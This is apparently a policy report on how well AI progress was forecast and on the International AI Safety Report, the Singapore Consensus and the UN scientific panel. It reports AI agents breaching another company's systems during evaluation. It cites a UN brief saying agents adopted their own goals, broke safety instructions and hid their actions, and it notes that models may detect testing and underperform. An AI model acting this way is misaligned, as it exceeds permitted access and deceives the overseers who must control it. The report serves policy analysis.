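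The first part of that claim fits the other evidence, including the 2022 tournament. The part about company heads is weaker because it rests on a general impression rather than a fixed list of their statements. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Todd also agrees that most forecasters were right about the wider economy, since AI has had no large effect on employment or output so far.

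He reported that three of his five formal forecasts had stayed within the range he gave, while the other two had predicted far slower progress than occurred. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. He had also given a Millennium Prize solution a 7% chance by December 2027.

Todd blames two mistakes. One was that he often put his forecast halfway between AI's old rate of improvement and the faster rate that began in 2024, because early in 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster rate would last, but it did continue.

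LEAP's experts seem to have made the same mistake in 2026. The time horizon was 1.5 hours in April, and they expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. That implies doubling about every seven months, the average METR had reported for 2019 to 2024. For more recent models METR had found doubling about every four months, and at that rate the time horizon would reach about 6.4 hours, close to the six hours Todd forecast.

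It is often sensible to expect a burst of progress to end, and the enthusiasts of the 1960s and 1980s would have forecast better if they had done so. Advice to extend the trend is also incomplete, because the forecaster has to decide how many past years to include. Even extending the recent trend sometimes produced forecasts that were too low. Many of the AI Digest's volunteers reasoned that revenue would grow two- or threefold, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

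The other mistake was to treat every percentage point as an equal step. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may expect it to keep gaining two points at a time. Todd argues that a steadily improving score tends to multiply, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Because scores can't exceed 100%, a better rule is that the odds of solving a problem keep multiplying. If a score starts at 2% (odds of 1 to 49) and the odds double every few months, the score reaches about 25% after four doublings and about 84% after eight.

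FrontierMath followed that pattern quite closely. The best score rose from 2% to about 41% in thirteen months, multiplying the odds by about 34, and then to 94% in the next nine months, multiplying them by about 23. The rule can also mislead. Some of the volunteers who overestimated SWE-bench Verified had argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, but progress slowed.

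### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters also expected AI to match their accuracy later than it did. In early 2026 LEAP asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test the institute runs. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

By July 2026 several AI systems were level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives a final probability. Some ForecastBench questions concern data series such as share prices, where computers have an advantage, while others come from prediction websites and often concern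 one-off events. Cassi's system ranked just above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction websites, but the gap was small enough to be chance.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. The superforecasters answered only once, in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare scores on different questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also quotes a panellist who warned that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one would eventually pass the superforecasters' score by luck. These criticisms are fair, though the company has an interest in the result. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

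The forecasting website Metaculus provides a more direct test, because its professionals and AI programs answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in the spring of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites Metaculus as finding that professionals led "by a large margin", but that was no longer true of the 2026 results.

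The four best individual forecasters that summer were still people, all of them professionals. Averaging forecasts from all 274 programs instead of the best ten gave a much worse result, because the weak programs pulled the average down. Anyone using AI forecasts therefore needs a record of which systems have done well, just as with human forecasters.

Opinions of AI forecasters have changed quickly. In August, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were close to human performance, a year after arguing that they could not compete. He now works with a company that builds them. Their advantage for governments is cost. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters may need weeks and thousands of dollars to study a question.

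The AI systems' record, like the superforecasters', still consists mostly of questions that close within months. Alexander's first open question is whether AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election. Policy choices depend on these forecasts. For example, a government deciding whether to license AI models needs to know how the danger would differ with and without licences. It will see only one of those outcomes, so an AI system's answer would be as hard to check as the LEAP panel's forecasts of deaths from malaria.

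## Consensus reports that advise governments on AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments seeking advice on AI have mostly asked for consensus reports that summarise existing research and largely avoid predictions. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on AI's risks. Two similar efforts followed, in Singapore and at the United Nations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, worked on all three.

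### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) followed in January 2025. The full edition had 96 contributors and covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many tasks.

Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. Several nominees worked for their governments, including the American, who came from the Department of Commerce. The panel helped to set the scope of the interim version and later commented on the full draft, according to the UK government. Companies including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also reviewed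 the 2025 text. But the writers had full discretion over the content, so no government or company could insist on a change. For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the panel gave only technical feedback. Britain still has some influence, because it commissioned that edition too and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

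Under the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and can note dissenting views. But the report describes camps of experts without naming or counting their members. On the chance of people losing control of AI within several years, it says that some experts "consider it implausible", some think it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be severe. Those views cover almost every possible answer, and a minister cannot tell whether the first camp is 5% of the field or 60%. A disclaimer says the report does not represent the views of the chair or of any individual contributor.

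The main findings include no probabilities for the risks they describe. Most of the dates are for how much computing power and money companies will spend on training their models.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government asked only what to study. On 26 April 2025 it gathered more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments for a one-day meeting on research priorities in AI safety, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out twelve days later. An expert committee that included Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley developed the document with input from the participants, as MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025) reports. The document covers assessing risks, building safe systems, and monitoring and controlling systems already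 in use.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, aims to identify research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable". That goal leaves little room for disagreement, because contested topics can be left off the list. The organisers call the text a living document and invite comments, and a 2026 edition has followed. Like the 2009 AAAI panel's research list, it can be useful without containing any forecast, but readers cannot use it to judge how soon the research will matter.

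### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 members for three-year terms, with the United States voting against. The members first met in March and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. After a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, the panel published its preliminary report in July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

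Governments cannot edit the panel's work, and the UN agency staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a council of 40 member states alongside the experts, to give the panel political weight as well as scientific credibility. Developing countries also wanted a formal link to governments, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, had represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations. He also notes that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies.

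The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect members to endorse every point. The executive summary does not show which points some members rejected. The panel divides the future into short, medium and long term without giving years, so "long term" could mean 2028 or 2060. It places integrated networks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in the medium term and agents that improve themselves in the long term.

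| | Who chose the experts | Who could insist on changes | How disagreement appears | Probabilities and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Britain chose the chair; governments nominated advisers | Nobody outside the writing group | Unnamed, uncounted camps | No risk probabilities; a few dates for computing power and cost |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | The organisers invited participants | The expert committee, after comments | Little room for it | None needed for its purpose |
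| UN panel, 2026 | The General Assembly | Nobody outside the panel | A general disclaimer | None for future developments |

These three documents share contributors or sources, so they are not independent opinions. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, had contributed to the 2025 report. Amandeep Singh Gill, who represented the UN on that report's advisory panel, coordinates the new panel's secretariat. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report as evidence, and *The Singapore Consensus* builds on that report.

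### The January 2025 text, checked in December 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2025 covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced its o3 model fifteen days later, so the benchmark scores in the main text were out of date before publication. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, added a note at the front saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach.

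Of the five statements checked in the table, only the one about computing power is a forecast. The other four describe AI at the end of 2024, so they show how quickly the text became outdated, not how accurate its forecasts were.

| Statement in January 2025 | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| If trends continue, some models will use about 100 times as much training computation by the end of 2026 | Depends on the baseline, and companies seldom publish the figures | Undecided |
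| AI cannot independently carry out long projects, such as multi-day programming or research | AI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 | Out of date |
| AI cannot do useful robotic tasks such as household work | Household robots still depended on human help when the company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 | Mostly still true |
| AI cannot consistently avoid false statements | The UN panel reported the same weakness in July 2026 | Still true |
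| Current AI lacks the capabilities to escape human control | AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in 2026 | No longer safe to assume |

The text contains two versions of the computing forecast. The summary uses the most computation-heavy models of 2023 as the baseline, while a later chapter uses OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023. A hundredfold increase therefore means either 2 × 10²⁷ or 5 × 10²⁷ operations.

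Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, as the forecast assumed, it would reach about 3.6 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. The forecast would then be correct by only one of the two baselines.

The claim about long projects also needs qualifying, because AI can now do some projects that would take people far longer than a few days but can't yet be relied on to finish every one. METR's measured time horizon was still only about three hours in May 2026.

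The most important change concerns loss of control. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first short brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

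Whether this contradicts the 2025 statement depends on the definition of loss of control. The 2025 definition was AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. People stopped the 2026 incident, so it doesn't meet that definition. The UN panel's definition is much easier to meet, because it covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Both events and the definition have changed, and an official comparing the two documents could easily attribute the whole difference to events.

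Bengio's team published two short updates, on capabilities and risks in October 2025 and on safeguards in November, before the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026. The updates brought the report's facts up to date, but slowly. The first came three months after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

The central judgement about future progress barely changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions. According to the 2025 edition, progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid "in the coming months and years". According to the 2026 edition, by 2030 it could slow or stall, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically. The later judgement includes a date, but no outcome in 2030 could show it to be wrong.

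The UN panel's report has gone out of date at a similar rate. It gave the best score on the FrontierMath test as 88%, but the record was 94% by September. Its chart showed OpenAI and Anthropic with combined annualised revenue of $72 billion, but their revenue reached $100 billion in the month the report came out.

### Where officials have asked for numbers

The European Union has made the clearest official request for AI forecasts. Under its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter define tiers of risk and estimate when their models will reach the next one. They must explain their assumptions. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on combined forecasts and surveys. This is close to what forecasting researchers would ask for, but the companies are forecasting their own products. Outsiders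 will also have trouble scoring the forecasts, because companies send the full documents to the Commission's AI Office and need to publish only summaries.

In its National Risk Register, the British government assigns sudden emergencies such as floods and pandemics to one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, based on the chance of a reasonable worst case over the next few years. It treats AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and gives it no band. Before the Bletchley summit, the Government Office for Science worked with experts on five scenarios for AI in 2030, which it presented as possibilities, not predictions.

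AI safety institutes usually use "elicitation" to mean getting the best performance out of a model, rather than getting probabilities from experts. The best-known expert elicitations of AI risk, such as the 2025 estimates of epidemic risk, came from the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute.

### Shared facts or cautious wording

Defenders of the consensus reports argue that governments need to agree on the facts before they can negotiate. At the launch of the UN report, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Gill told the UN that the report puts the evidence into "a shared scientific language". Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make the related point in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that managing these risks will take coordination among actors with different interests, values and perceptions.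 Two of those researchers also worked on the 2025 report.

This is a strong argument, because American and Chinese experts both helped to produce the 2025 report, and a more accurate forecast from ten superforecasters would not have as much influence in a negotiation. But Gill overstated the case by calling the findings "independently verified". The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it took its headline benchmark scores from Epoch AI and the company Scale AI.

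The further claim that such reports are not forecasts is harder to accept. The UN panel's main warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, is partly a claim about the future. Both groups also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act needlessly if they act early, or too late if they wait. Weighing these risks requires some idea of how likely the danger is and when it might arrive.

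Critics say that seeking agreement produces bland text. None of the three groups required unanimity, but a sentence that 40 people can accept will usually be milder than one that 25 of them would write. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. He thinks this attempt at neutrality is itself political, because policymakers around the world will copy the wording. He may be right about the definition, but elsewhere in the report the panel says plainly that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

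The September brief is better evidence against the criticism that consensus reports are bland. In it, the panel wrote that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Experts who work by consensus can evidently be blunt about what has already happened. The panel was more guarded about the future and declined to predict a severe loss of control, but it added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable.

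The brief also addresses part of the complaint about slow updates, since it came out within weeks of the incident. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, takes six or seven years to complete each cycle, and governments approve its summaries for policymakers. The UN's AI panel reports every year and can publish briefs in between, but Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Publishing both seems sensible, as long as readers know which kind they are reading.

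In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the 2025 report, argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics and the record of craters. Extinction from AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether they are well calibrated about events that almost never happen.

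The evidence supports the reports' position on extinction, since estimates of the risk have varied enormously with who was asked and how the question was worded. A government that based a law on one of these estimates would be relying on little more than the choice of respondents and wording.

Leaving the numbers out doesn't remove the problem, however. Granger Morgan found that experts who agree on a word such as "likely" may mean very different probabilities. A government that does nothing is also acting on an estimate, namely that the risk is low enough to ignore. Wide probability bands like those in Britain's risk register would avoid false precision. The objection is also much weaker for the steps that might lead to a disaster, such as AI handling longer tasks, because researchers have measured those many times and can score forecasts about them within a year or two.

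### One sentence, rewritten

The UN panel noted in its July report that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, it wrote, agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". This forecast is reasonable, but nobody could mark it right or wrong because it doesn't specify when "soon" ends or how often an agent must succeed. "Days or weeks" is also a wide range, since a task of several weeks may be ten times as long as one of two days.

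With the figures available in July 2026, the panel could have written something like this:

> Will METR report, by 31 December 2027, an AI model that completes software tasks that take an expert 40 hours, 80% of the time? Our nine experts give probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 35, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90%. The two experts with the lowest estimates expect small errors to pile up over long tasks. The two with the highest expect AI to speed up its own development. If METR reports a model that reaches 10 hours on the same measure, governments should require developers to show outside testers that they can detect and stop an agent that leaves its test environment.

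The nine probabilities are imaginary, but the rest follows from published figures. Forty hours is one working week. The best model was at 3.1 hours in May 2026, so reaching 40 would take about 3.7 doublings. That happens around August 2027 if each doubling takes four months, and around July 2028 if each takes seven. The deadline falls between the two dates, so people who expect the fast trend should answer the question differently from those who expect the slow one.

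Printing all nine answers shows how far apart the experts are, which the median of 40% alone would not, and lets anyone score each answer later.

Readers can check the sceptics' reasoning with arithmetic. A 40-hour task is about thirteen 3.1-hour tasks in a row. If an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, it finishes the whole task only about 6% of the time (0.8¹³). To finish 80% of the time, it would need to succeed at each part about 98% of the time. The optimists can answer that agents find and fix many of their own mistakes, which may be why the time horizon has kept doubling. Outsiders could test this disagreement by planting errors early in long tasks and counting how many the agents correct.

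The 10-hour trigger comes from asking how long a government needs to respond. Suppose it takes eight months to write the rule and train the testers. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the trigger should be

40 ÷ 2^(8/*d*) hours

This gives about 18 hours if *d* is seven months and 10 hours if *d* is four months. The lower figure is safer, because a government that prepared for the slow trend would be late if the fast one continued. Even on the slow trend, a model would reach 10 hours by about May 2027, so the government would not have to wait long to start preparing.

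Unlike the others, the last sentence of the rewritten passage depends on a value judgement about whether the protection is worth the cost to developers. The UN panel's mandate also bars it from telling governments what to do, so the panel could supply the question, the probabilities and the reasons, and a government could add the trigger and the rule.

A trigger also depends on accurate measurement. The UN panel warns that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, and might then perform below their ability. A company could keep its strongest model unreleased, and METR may never measure it. The rule would therefore have to cover unreleased models, and testers would need access to them inside the company.
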